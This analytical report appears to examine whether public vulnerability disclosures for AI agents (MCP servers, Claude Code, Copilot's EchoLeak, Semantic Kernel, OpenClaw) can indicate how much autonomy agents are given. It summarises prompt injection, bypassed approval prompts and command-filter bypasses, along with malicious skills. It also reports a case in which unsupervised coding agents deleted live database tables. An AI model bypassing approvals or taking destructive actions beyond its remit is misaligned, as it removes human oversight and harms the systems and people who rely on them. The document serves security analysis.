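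Total flaw counts should show less depletion for agents than for OpenBSD as long as vendors keep adding tools. Researchers could still usefully apply the OpenBSD method of dating each flaw by when the faulty code was added. A rise in flaws from recent tools would suggest that agents had gained new access, while a rise in flaws from old code would suggest more or better searching.

Calendar effects are likely to carry over to AI agent disclosures as well. Of the 132 flaws that Malaiya lists for IIS from 1996 to 2007, 28 appeared in December, compared with the 11 expected from an even spread. Rescorla noticed many entries dated 31 December 1999 and suspected end-of-year tidying. A forecaster should compare a month with the same month a year earlier before interpreting a jump.

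The assumption that search effort grows with the number of users is weaker. It was plausible when people found most flaws by hand and chose popular targets, but a scan like Padilla's can cover an MCP server with ten users as easily as one with a million.

The older studies also leave out autonomy. Every copy of Apache answers requests without human approval, so researchers could not compare supervised copies with unsupervised ones. In the user-based model, 10,000 people who approve each of an agent's commands would add as much effort as 10,000 who approve none. A version for deployed autonomy would have to count unsupervised use separately, and fitting it would require the measurements of that use that disclosures are supposed to replace.

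## How many agent vulnerabilities have been published?

Published counts of flaws in AI agents or the tools they connect to range from 24 to 363 for the period up to early 2026. The totals depend heavily on what each researcher includes, because AI agents, unlike a single software product, have no clear boundary. Some of the variation arises because the counts cover different things, but even counts with nearly the same subject differ about fourfold.

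### The largest count

Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* (2026) has the largest dataset. Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company searched a database of 330,239 CVEs by keyword, then used a language model to check the matches and sort them into eight categories. They found 6,086 AI-related CVEs from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025.

Most of these have little to do with agents. More than half (3,127) concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, and 1,624 concern machine-learning frameworks such as TensorFlow. Only 363 have the label "agentic AI", and 102 have the label "MCP servers". One CVE can have several labels, so the eight categories add up to 8,204, which is more than the total number of CVEs. The agentic and MCP categories together contain between 363 CVEs, if every MCP flaw is also labelled agentic, and 465, if none is.

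Agentic CVEs rose from 74 in 2024 to 263 in 2025. The CVE list as a whole grew by only 17.9%, so the agentic share tripled, from 0.18% to 0.55%. Girnus and colleagues also found a broader shift from infrastructure flaws to application flaws, which they interpret as attackers following AI adoption into production. The counts alone are not enough to show this, because a CVE records a reported flaw, not an attack. If the interpretation is right, disclosures are less likely to be a leading indicator, because the flaws would be following adoption.

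Of the 102 MCP flaws, 95 are from 2025. The other seven are hard to explain because the report puts the number before 2025 at zero in one place and "near zero" in another, and MCP did not exist until November 2024. They could be older records in which "MCP" means something else, or records from January 2026, since the team queried its database late that month. Outsiders cannot easily check because the method description gives neither the keywords nor an error rate for the language model. Only 664 of the 6,086 records have a weakness type, so the dataset is a poor guide to how the mix of flaws is changing. The March 2026 edition appears to be the latest.

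### From 119 matches to 24 flaws

He and colleagues studied MCP alone and sorted the records by hand. They searched the CVE list for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" in records from January 2025 to February 2026, then removed those that did not belong:

| Step | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matches | | 119 |
| Duplicates and reserved or rejected entries | 11 | 108 |
| "MCP" meant something else | 72 | 36 |
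| No specific MCP component affected | 8 | 28 |
| Incomplete or unconfirmed | 4 | 24 |

The same initials are also used in chip packaging, industrial control systems and healthcare, so two-thirds of the valid matches were irrelevant. Reporting the raw number of matches would have overstated this dataset's total fivefold.

Fourteen of the 24 flaws are rated critical, seven high, two medium and one low. Seven are command injection, five are path traversal (reaching files outside a permitted folder) and four are other ways to run code remotely, which together make up two-thirds of the dataset. Eleven of the flaws are in MCP servers, eight are in clients (the programs that connect to servers) and five are in the development kits that programmers use to build both.

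The severity figures are less reliable than they look. He and colleagues class 87.5% of MCP flaws as critical or high, whereas Girnus and colleagues give 38.2%. Part of the difference is that the lower figure seems to be a share of all MCP records, including those with no severity score. He and colleagues also depart from the standard severity bands. One of the Git server flaws they class as critical scores only 8.1 in their own reference list, under an older version of CVSS.

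At least one of the 24 is not an MCP flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) describes a copying mistake in nvhdmi-mcp, a Linux driver that handles sound over HDMI. Two researchers checked the filtering by reviewing 30 of the excluded records, so they could not have caught records like this one that were wrongly kept.

The dataset also lacks some well-known flaws. In July 2025, the security company Tenable (2025) described a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers. He et al. mention this flaw in their review of earlier work but do not include it in their 24.

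Even a perfect list of MCP flaws would include some that don't involve agents and miss some that do. Two of the 24 are in Orval, a program that generates code from the description of an online service. In one of them, a developer who gave Orval a malicious description could run an attacker's code without any AI model taking part. The 24 do not include the consent flaw in Claude Code, even though Claude Code is an agent that can connect to MCP servers.

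### The false peak of January 2025

Fourteen of the 24 records are dated January 2025, but this peak comes from the way the dataset handles dates. For 20 of the 24 flaws, the sources that He and colleagues used gave only a year, and their software recorded each date as 1 January of that year. Taken literally, the dates would wrongly suggest that disclosures peaked when MCP was about two months old, long before most people used it.

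They warn readers about the 14 records but call January 2026, which has seven, the next clear burst. That burst is almost certainly false too. Only four records have a date more precise than the year, and three of those fall in September and December 2025, so at most one of the 21 records dated January has a real date.

Better dates were available for these four flaws. The three Git server flaws became public on 17 December 2025, and OSV's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) gives the Linux flaw's publication time to the second, on 16 December. The dataset has only two records for that December, so at least two of the four flaws are in the wrong month. If the misdated flaws are among the 14, they appear more than eleven months early. An error of that size could make a lagging indicator look like a leading one.

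### Why similar counts disagree

The two MCP totals, 102 and 24, differ by a factor of about four. He and colleagues list 17 flaws with 2025 identifiers, while the larger dataset has 95, more than five times as many.

Strict filtering explains only a small part of this. Before the last two steps, He and colleagues had 36 records in which "MCP" meant the protocol. Even if they had kept them all, at least 59 of the 95 would still be missing. Their search probably missed some of those records, and Girnus and colleagues probably accepted some that a stricter reader would reject. A keyword search misses a record that names the flawed product without mentioning MCP. A language model might identify such a record as MCP-related from the product name, but it might also apply that label wrongly.

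Shi and colleagues ran almost the same search as He and colleagues. In February 2026 they searched the US National Vulnerability Database for "MCP" and got 116 matches. Two of the researchers then picked out 35 flaws in open-source MCP servers, about three times as many server flaws as He and colleagues kept. Because the searches were so similar, most of that gap probably comes from human judgement about which records to keep and what to call a server.

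| Source | What it counted | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | CVEs in MCP servers, clients and development kits, January 2025 to February 2026 | 24 |
| Shi and colleagues | CVEs in open-source MCP servers, up to February 2026 | 35 |
| Shi and colleagues | The same CVEs plus flaws described in GitHub issues | 53 |
| Girnus and colleagues | CVEs labelled "MCP servers", 2025 | 95 |

The third row shows the effect of looking beyond the CVE list. Shi and colleagues read the issue pages of 100 popular servers, where users and developers discuss problems, and found 18 more valid flaws, which increased their total by half.

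A fourth researcher, former McAfee security chief Arve Kjoelen, counted 99 MCP-related CVEs for 2025, according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a post from the security vendor Helmet. That is close to the count of 95, which suggests that the count of 24 is much too low, although two broad searches could share the same false matches. Forkast's *The structural cost of the MCP security crisis* (2026) gave a less careful total of "over 40" in early August 2026, less than half of the 95 or 99 counted for 2025 alone.

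### Counts for 2026

Counts of AI-related CVEs differ in growth rate as well as in total. *Patch, track, repeat*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, searches for a list of names and phrases that includes PyTorch, ChatGPT, Claude Code and "prompt injection". It found 168 AI-related CVEs in 2024 and 330 in 2025, an increase of 96%. For the same two years, Girnus and colleagues counted 1,583 and 2,130, an increase of 35%. Their growth rate is lower partly because hardware, their largest category, grew by only 21.6%.

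Keyword lists also go out of date. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* (2026) reports 452 AI-related CVEs for the first half of 2026. Adding the keyword "openclaw", the name of a popular AI agent, brings in another 536 and more than doubles the total. The newsletter's author is reconsidering whether to publish the figure. Girnus and colleagues had forecast 350 to 550 agentic CVEs for all of 2026, and that one product nearly reached the top of the range in six months.

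Kaspersky's *The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold* (2026) reports 935 flaws in AI and language-model services for the second quarter of 2026, ten times the figure for the last quarter of 2025. That implies about 94 flaws in the earlier quarter, whereas Girnus and colleagues found an average of more than 500 AI-related CVEs per quarter in 2025. Kaspersky evidently uses a much narrower definition, although it draws on more records. It combines the CVE list with GitHub advisories and Russia's BDU database, and its figures for past quarters can change from one edition to the next (*Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026*, 2026). A forecaster testing whether the series gave early warning would therefore need the figures published at the time.

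None of these later counts separates agents from other AI products. Academic studies divide the subject in other ways. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, sorts records into non-AI flaws, flaws in the AI supply chain and adversarial attacks on AI. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) starts from GitHub advisories.

### What a usable series needs

The results of scanning agents' code directly depend even more on the method than counts from the public record do. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-in-SoS*, ran automated analysis on 222 MCP server projects and found at least one weakness in 191 of them. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used AI to search more than 19,000 such projects and concluded that only 4.1% of the flaws it flagged were exploitable. In Zha and colleagues' sample, the confirmed share was 83%. Someone has at least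 judged the flaw in each published disclosure to be real, so disclosures are still worth counting if the count meets four conditions.

A count of agent vulnerabilities needs a fixed list of products. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* comes closer to this than the keyword searches do, with 50 CVEs associated with Anthropic's Claude. A count by product can include the Claude Code consent flaw however its description is worded. Products should be chosen by how many people use them. Epoch AI's chart of the whole CVE list shows an organisation separately only if it is a vendor of widely deployed products or a major open-source project, and has at least 50 CVEs since 2020. For agents, the 50-CVE minimum would exclude new vendors and favour products already known to have many flaws.

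A fixed list of products would have missed OpenClaw, so the compilers have to add products occasionally. When they add one, they should include its earlier flaws and publish the total with and without it. Otherwise the total would appear to surge in the month they extended the list.

Each flaw needs an exact publication date from the official record. If only the year is known, the flaw can count towards the annual total but not a monthly one. If the researcher gives the date of the first private report, that is worth recording too, because it helps to distinguish delays in discovery from delays in publication.

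The compilers also need to state their inclusion rule precisely enough that two people applying it would usually make the same decision. They could include a flaw only if an attacker could use it to make an agent act, or reach data, beyond what its user had allowed. That would exclude the Linux driver and Orval flaws described above. They must also decide whether to count a GitHub advisory without a CVE, such as the one for Claude Code's unclear startup warning. Publishing the rejected records, with reasons, would let others find mistakes. He and colleagues now maintain an expanded version of their original 24-record dataset and invite corrections. They add flaws through periodic manual reviews, so the dataset's growth will depend partly on how often they do those reviews.

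Finally, the series should include a count of the distinct products affected. Shi and colleagues' 53 flaws were spread across 45 servers, while the 536 records that Cisco Talos added came from searching for one agent's name. Flaws spread across many products are better evidence that many developers are giving agents access to new things. A cluster around one product could result from a few people examining it very closely, as happened in 2021, when AI-related CVEs rose from 194 to 539 in a year. Girnus and colleagues attribute that rise to a single audit by Google of its own TensorFlow framework.

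## What do the types of flaw reveal about agents' access?

A flaw that crashes a model server and one that lets an attacker make an agent send out private files each count as one disclosure, but only the second reveals much about what agents can access. Forecasters could sort disclosures by type and track the flaws that involve access separately. A change in their share of disclosures might be informative even if the total was unreliable. However, someone would have to work out from each notice what the agent could do, and many notices contain little more than a short description and a few standard labels.

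### What 295 advisories contain

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined how well those labels describe software built on large language models (LLMs). They searched the GitHub advisories published from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "gpt", "langchain" and "mcp", and found 295 matches affecting 133 software packages. After reading each package's documentation, they judged that 84 packages, with 226 advisories, would lose their main purpose without a language model. Another 16 packages, with 34 advisories, were general tools that people often use alongside models, such as databases. The other 33 packages had little to do with models, so their 35 advisories were false matches.

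The team drew a random sample of 100 from the 260 relevant advisories. Two researchers independently labelled each one using a list of ten risks to LLM applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation. An advisory could have several labels. Their agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa and 0.95 on Gwet's AC1, two standard measures that discount agreement that could occur by chance and have a maximum of 1. Kappa tends to be lower when one answer is much more common than the other, which may explain the gap, since most advisories lack most of the labels. The scores cover all the categories together, so agreement on a hard category could have been lower. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

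| OWASP risk category (2025) | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have more than one label. No advisory in the sample fell into the other two categories, system prompt leakage and misinformation.

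The largest category, "supply chain", is of little use for measuring access. It covers risks from models, data, tools and other components that a developer takes from someone else. Most open-source packages are such components, whether they give an agent control of a bank account or only count words. "Unbounded consumption" covers flaws that exhaust a server or run up a bill, which can also occur without an agent having any special access.

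"Excessive agency", meaning that a model has more autonomy or permission than is safe, is the type of flaw most relevant to agents' access. If its 20% share holds for all 260 relevant advisories, about 52 of them involve it, though with sampling error alone the number could be roughly 36 to 68. Small changes from year to year would therefore be hard to detect. Researchers would need to label about 1,100 advisories in each year, more than four times as many as the study found, to detect a rise from 20% to 25% by the usual statistical standards.

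Ten of the 18 prompt-injection advisories also have the excessive-agency label. In those cases, an attacker could influence the model's instructions, and the model could trigger an action with serious consequences. This overlap fits the theory that access makes untrusted text more dangerous.

### Familiar weaknesses reached through a model

The CWE labels look similar to those for other software. Shifat and colleagues found 99 CWE types among the 295 advisories. The most common were code injection (24), one form of command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), in which a program rebuilds stored data without checking that it is safe. They found no evidence of a new class of weakness specific to language models. Command injection was the most common type in He and colleagues' MCP dataset.

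The result is plausible, because developers have made these mistakes for decades and a model mainly gives attackers another way to exploit them. But CWE labels are poorly suited to identifying new kinds of flaw, because advisory writers must choose from an existing catalogue and may pick a familiar type even when a newer one fits. CWE-1427, the type for prompt injection, is not among the ten most common labels in the study.

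One of the advisories concerns spacy-llm, a package that connects language models to a text-processing library. According to Shifat and colleagues, the flaw could be reached through prompt templates. It is correctly labelled CWE-94, for code injection, but a code injection flaw in a website with no AI would get the same label. GitHub's structured fields record the package, the affected versions, the severity and whether a fix exists, but not whether a model was involved, so the researchers had to read the documentation for 133 packages.

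In the sample, the CWE label is weakly associated with excessive agency. Of the 11 advisories labeled CWE-77 (command injection), 8 also involved excessive agency, compared with 5 of the 9 labeled CWE-78, which covers the same mistake when the command goes to the operating system. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance, or to which of the two similar labels the advisory's writer preferred. A forecaster could use command injection to choose which advisories to read first, but would still need to read them.

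### What OWASP's categories combine

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. OWASP's fuller version of the entry illustrates them, in order, with a tool meant for reading documents that can also delete them, a tool meant for reading a database that logs in with an account that can change it, and a tool that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The first two examples concern privilege, and only the third concerns autonomy. The 20% share could therefore rise because developers carelessly gave tools database accounts with too many permissions, even if people still approved every action.

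The category codes also change between editions. OWASP published a new list in August 2026, in which excessive agency rose from sixth place to third. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, gives the new order. The code LLM03, which meant supply chain in the 2025 list, now means excessive agency. A program that matched the codes alone would therefore treat the 44% share for supply chain as an earlier figure for excessive agency.

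The list is mostly a survey of expert opinion, so excessive agency's rise to third place may not mean that agents are gaining autonomy. Practitioners' votes determine three-quarters of the ranking. The rest comes from records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, according to ReversingLabs, another security vendor. The records come from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm involving AI, so they mix disclosed flaws with damage that occurred. OWASP had not used such data in earlier rankings, so part of any change in rank could come from the new method. This is less of a concern for excessive agency, because Invicti reports that the vote and the incident data agreed most clearly on that category.

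Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* explains that it would not have made the top ten on raw incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. Labelling may also contribute, because prompt injection is a way into a system and the public record often describes only what the attacker could do once inside. When Shifat and colleagues' annotators read advisories for how the attacker got in as well as what the attack achieved, they found prompt injection in 18% of them.

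OWASP's separate list for agents, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), includes categories for tool misuse, unexpected code execution, and identity and privilege abuse. These relate more closely to access, but a case's category may still describe how the attack starts rather than what the agent could reach. The list also illustrates its "rogue agents" category with an incident at Replit, a coding platform, which is a case of harm rather than a disclosed flaw.

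### What severity scores show about privilege

CVSS has no field for an agent's privilege, since "privileges required" covers only the privileges an attacker needs. The "user interaction" field records whether anyone other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. A flaw that bypasses approval prompts can be scored "none" even if the product requires approval for most actions, so that value doesn't show that the agent acts without approval.

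The damage fields are better evidence, because an attacker who uses an agent to steal data can only take what the agent, or the computer running it, could reach. A "high" rating for loss of confidentiality therefore implies some access, although it does not identify the files or accounts. CVSS 3.1 also has a "scope" field, which records whether the damage extends beyond the part of the system that contains the flaw. This field could help identify agents connected to other services if the people who assign scores agreed on how to use it.

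Microsoft and the US standards agency NIST rated EchoLeak differently. EchoLeak is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's assistant for office documents and email. In the copy of the record held by GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, Microsoft scores the flaw 9.3 and NIST scores it 7.5. They also disagree on whether an attacker could alter any data, and on the flaw's scope, the field that might indicate how far Copilot's access extended. Microsoft gives the scope as "changed" and NIST gives it as "unchanged".

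The total score doesn't measure autonomy either. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025) describes a flaw, scored 8.7, that let an attacker run a command in Claude Code without the user's approval. The overly broad list of approved commands in the same product scores 7.1. The agent skipped a confirmation in both cases, and all the fields describing the attacker's route are identical. The scores differ because the first flaw could let an attacker change data and disrupt the system, while the second could only expose data.

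### A coding scheme for one advisory

Since none of the standard labels records access directly, a forecaster would have to extract it by hand. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) sorts one agent's advisories by component and attack technique, but measuring access calls for different questions. Five would cover most of what matters:

1. **Tools:** Which tools could the model call, and could they read, change, send or run things?
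2. **Credentials:** Whose accounts, passwords or permissions did the agent use?
3. **Approval:** Was there a step at which a person had to approve the action, and did the flaw bypass it?
4. **Default:** Did the flaw affect the standard settings, or only an option that someone had to choose?
5. **Damage:** What is the worst result that the notice describes?

Coders should give a source for each answer and record "not stated" separately from "no", because a product may have an approval step that the notice doesn't mention. They should also note when a detail comes from a news report or a researcher's article instead of the vendor, because well-publicised flaws will otherwise seem to involve more access than obscure ones.

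The scheme gives very different results for three well-documented flaws. EchoLeak, which became public in June 2025, could let an outsider obtain an organisation's internal data through Copilot. The second, Claude Code's generous command list, became public that August. The third is in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source framework for building agents. The framework can run an agent's code in an isolated cloud environment, but the flaw let an attacker write files to the computer that hosted the agent.

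| Question | EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Command list, Claude Code | File writing, Semantic Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Not stated by the vendor | Commands that could read files and send data | Running isolated code and copying files to the host |
| Credentials | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Approval | Not stated | Present and bypassed | None described |
| Default | Not stated | Yes | Yes, for developers who used one optional plugin |
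| Damage | Disclosure of information | Disclosure of a file's contents | Possible control of the host computer |

Microsoft's official description of EchoLeak is one sentence long and covers only the damage an attacker could do. Positive Technologies' *Microsoft · M365 Copilot · CVE-2025-32711*, from a security company's database, adds that an attacker could take data from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams. A short notice makes sense for a service that runs on the vendor's own computers. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to do, so they did not need a list of affected settings. A year later, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) described another Copilot flaw in almost the same words.

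EchoLeak's type has also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), last modified in August 2025, lists it as CWE-77, while the current record lists it as CWE-74, a broader type that covers injection in general. Past values in a monthly series by type could therefore change, as Kaspersky's quarterly totals can.

The Claude Code notice is much more detailed. OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025) identifies the default list as the cause, and GitLab (2025) adds that a reliable attack required a way to get untrusted content into the model's input. The notice does not describe which files the agent could open, because that depended on where each user ran it.

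For Semantic Kernel, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592 Detail* (2026) again uses an old label, path traversal (CWE-22), and suggests that developers could add a filter to check where files go. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-531* (2026) gives the severity as 9.9. A longer article by Microsoft (2026) explains that the company had accidentally made the file-copying function available to the model. Microsoft fixed the flaw by withdrawing the function from the model and checking file locations. Anyone coding the flaw as a sign of growing access would therefore need to mark that access as unintended.

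Microsoft's article appeared on 7 May 2026, 90 days after the official record. Forecasters can count a flaw on the day it is disclosed, but they may have to wait months for a fuller account of what the agent could reach, and for many flaws nobody will write one.

A flaw can also allow far more damage than the agent's intended access would. Microsoft describes a second Semantic Kernel flaw, in a search function. Its researchers built an agent that looked up hotels and found that an attacker could use the search to run code on the host computer. A coder who judged by damage would record a very powerful agent, although the developer had only let it search for hotels. Only the access the developer intended is evidence of how much people trust agents, so the scheme needs one tools entry for that access and another for what the flaw made possible.

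None of the three vendor notices contains an answer to the question about credentials, the most direct measure of privilege. Three examples chosen for their differences cannot show how often advisories omit this information, but they suggest that the first result from coding a larger sample would be the proportion that omit it. If 80% of notices lacked an answer, a trend in the other 20% might reflect which vendors write detailed advisories.

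### How to read a bypassed approval

Reports about approval steps come closest to measuring autonomy, but they are ambiguous. A report that an attacker bypassed an approval step shows that the product had one, which is evidence that the vendor expected people to supervise at least some of the agent's actions. It also shows that the agent could do something important without approval.

The overly broad command list is evidence of both oversight and autonomy. Anthropic asked users to confirm risky commands but exempted those it considered safe, and the flaw was in how commands were sorted into the two groups. A later flaw also involved both oversight and autonomy. OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026) describes how a user could enter a permissive mode of Claude Code, in which the agent works with less supervision, without seeing the prompt that asks whether to trust a folder. That prompt was a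 check on when to allow the mode.

Bypass reports could therefore rise because a vendor added approval steps to an agent that had none, which reduces autonomy, or because it exempted more actions from existing steps, which increases autonomy. Reports might also rise and then fall as autonomy grows, because an agent that asks for approval of everything has few exemptions to exploit, one that asks about some actions has many, and one that never asks has no approval step to bypass. No one has tested this pattern, but if it holds, the number of bypass reports would be misleading just as agents became most independent.

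Coders could reduce the ambiguity by checking release notes, which often show whether the exemption or the approval prompt was the newer feature. If researchers found a way to abuse an exemption soon after the vendor added it, the report reflects a recent step towards autonomy, whereas if the prompt was new, it reflects a step towards supervision.

An approval step is also weak evidence that users are paying attention. GitLab notes that Claude Code's startup warning may not have been clear to users. Salomon, Shaked and Noga of Bluebear Security warn in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) that badly placed approvals cause fatigue, so people click through them. Coders can record that a product had an approval step, but not whether users read the prompt.

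### Access on offer and access in use

Even if every flaw were classified correctly, the results would not show how many users grant the access that a product offers. The notices do not give the number of developers who used the Semantic Kernel plugin, and the 20% share for excessive agency would be the same whether almost all users of those packages gave an agent broad permissions or hardly any did.

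Salomon and colleagues describe a case that shows what product records leave out. Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts for individual commands because the prompts slowed them down, and their computers held credentials for the company's live databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in those databases. The tables were temporary, the developers had meant to rebuild them, and the company lost no data, but the agents' controls could not have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one.

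Every component had worked as documented, so there was no product flaw to publish. The danger came from a combination of settings, credentials and tasks that existed only at that company. The case is anonymous, comes from a security vendor and doesn't show how common such arrangements are. It is still a clearer example of deployed autonomy than any of the three coded advisories, because the people involved had chosen to let their agents act alone on important systems.

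Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams keep a standing record of each such combination, listing the agents affected, what they can reach, the missing control, and the dates the exposure was first and last confirmed. This would supply most of the information missing from public advisories. But companies have good reasons to keep these records private, because a published list of unsupervised agents with access to live databases would help attackers choose targets.

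## What happened with the OpenClaw advisories?

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. In *Agents on the Patch Path*, Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) collected every advisory that GitHub had reviewed by 23 September 2026 and found 629 for OpenClaw, more than for any other project of any kind.

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released the agent as Clawdbot on 24 November 2025. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a weekend project for the Mac that could already run commands and change files. After Anthropic raised trademark concerns, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw two days later. It then spread faster than any earlier project on GitHub. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February, and a foundation was announced to look after the code.

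### What OpenClaw can reach

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* traces the path of a message through the system. An adapter for one of 15 messaging platforms receives the message and checks whether the sender is on a list of permitted people. A central gateway authenticates the connection and passes the message to a language model, which may call a tool. If the tool call is a command, a filter compares it with a list of permitted commands and looks for a saved approval. The command then runs on the user's machine, with full access to its files and programs unless the user has set up a sandbox.

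Users can also install "skills", which are packages of instructions written by other people. The agent trusts these instructions as much as its owner's. Li and colleagues report that investigators eventually identified 1,184 malicious skills in OpenClaw's marketplace. These skills, like the malicious packages in GitHub's database, don't belong in a count of disclosed flaws.

### Advisories and popularity, week by week

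*A Security Analysis* counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, in three waves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, later fetched 602 from GitHub for the period up to 15 May. Subtracting one total from the other gives an approximate fourth period. Li and colleagues' dated totals of GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, allow a comparison with popularity:

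| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Advisories per day | New stars per day (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 15,000 until 2 February, then 7,500 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | 7,500 until 24 February, then 3,800 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | 4,000 until 24 March, then under 1,000 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 | Under 1,000 in late April |

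Interest in OpenClaw, as measured by new stars, peaked at about 17,000 a day around 30 January. Advisories were most frequent roughly three to four weeks later, between 17 and 28 February. They continued at more than four a day after star growth had fallen by over 90%.

Advisories came more slowly in early March than the average for March and early April suggests. Gooding (2026), in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking*, found 255 advisories on the project's security page on 10 March. That implies about three a day at the start of the month and six a day from 10 March until mid-April. Li and colleagues describe a surge of adoption in China in March, when traffic from Chinese internet addresses rose by 1,436% in a month. Those new users may explain the faster rate after 10 March, but *A Security Analysis* attributes the third wave of disclosures to a maturing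 disclosure process and a wider group of researchers.

Stars measure interest rather than use, and the better measures of use are too poorly documented to compare with the advisories. ClawBeat's *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), a news site's summary of a newsletter, reports 4.7 million downloads in a single week but does not give the date.

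Counts of installations visible on the internet are worse. Li and colleagues cite figures of more than 500,000, 30,000 and 15,000 from other work, and Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding of "tens of thousands". ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), which summarises a blog post, gives a figure of over 135,000 without naming the scanner. Some of these figures may cover every reachable installation and others only the vulnerable ones. Without the original scans and their dates and methods, a forecaster can't tell whether installations rose before or after the advisories. Even a good scan would miss installations not exposed to the internet, and would not show which users had kept the approval prompts on.

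### Where the flaws were

*A Security Analysis* sorts the advisories by component at two dates, in February and April. Comparing the February shares with those of the 280 advisories added afterwards shows the change more clearly than comparing the two totals:

| Component | February (190 advisories) | Added by April (280 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Command filter | 24% | 11% |
| Gateway | 21% | 29% |
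| Tool dispatch | 21% | 10% |
| Messaging adapters | 18% | 30% |
| Sandbox | 9% | 8% |
| Plugins and skills | 4% | 8% |
| Everything else | 3% | 4% |

The early advisories were more often about what the agent could do without approval, and the later ones about who could give it instructions. A forecaster might read this as a change in how people used OpenClaw, perhaps from running it alone to sharing it through group chats. But the shift could also have happened because researchers finished with the command filter and moved on to the gateway and adapters.

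Repeated mistakes also inflated the totals. The command filter judged a command by its text, on the assumption that the text showed what would run. Between 22 and 24 February, the developers fixed three separate bypasses that resulted from this assumption. One involved line breaks, another involved programs that can start other programs, and the third involved abbreviated options. *A Security Analysis* suggests that the same assumption accounts for a larger group of the filter's 77 advisories, but doesn't give a number.

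A bigger cluster of 13 advisories describes the same error in adapters for different messaging platforms. Each adapter recognised people by a display name or username that anyone could change or take over. A single shared identity check would have prevented all 13. Separate entries are correct under the CVE rules, but the advisories reflect one design decision and many adapters. For measuring access, the number of adapters is more useful than the number of advisories, and it was visible in the code before anyone found a flaw.

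### Why the advisories ran ahead of the CVEs

OpenClaw published more than 200 advisories within about three weeks of going viral, and most had no CVE. Gooding reports that many projects now publish only a GitHub advisory at first and request a CVE later, if at all, because a CVE requires extra paperwork and waiting.

VulnCheck, a security company and numbering authority, tried to close the gap by calling "dibs" on 170 OpenClaw advisories at once. Numbering authorities use this informal claim to signal that they intend to evaluate a flaw and may assign it a CVE. VulnCheck explained that its clients were interested in such flaws. It had already contacted two of the project's maintainers. One did not answer, and the other replied: "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

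MITRE, which supervises part of the numbering system, refused the request. It objected that dibs apply to an individual vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that having many advisories did not make a supplier eligible. VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format. The refusal concerned the procedure and left open other routes to a CVE, which VulnCheck used. A record in GCVE (2026) shows that VulnCheck assigned and published one of these CVEs on 5 March, and it did the same for at least six others that day.

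The number of CVEs therefore depended partly on whether a third party had a commercial reason to create them. The delay continued into spring. OpenClaw fixed one flaw in version 2026.3.28, and VulnCheck published it as a CVE on 28 April, a month after the date in the version number (GCVE, 2026).

Security specialists disagreed about whether the gap mattered. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL, a response team in Luxembourg, asked why anyone needed a CVE for a flaw that already had a documented public advisory. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore answered that many organisations ignore anything without a CVE. The repository is the quicker source for forecasters tracking OpenClaw, but the CVE list makes it easier to compare OpenClaw with products whose makers don't use GitHub.

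### Two databases, opposite trends

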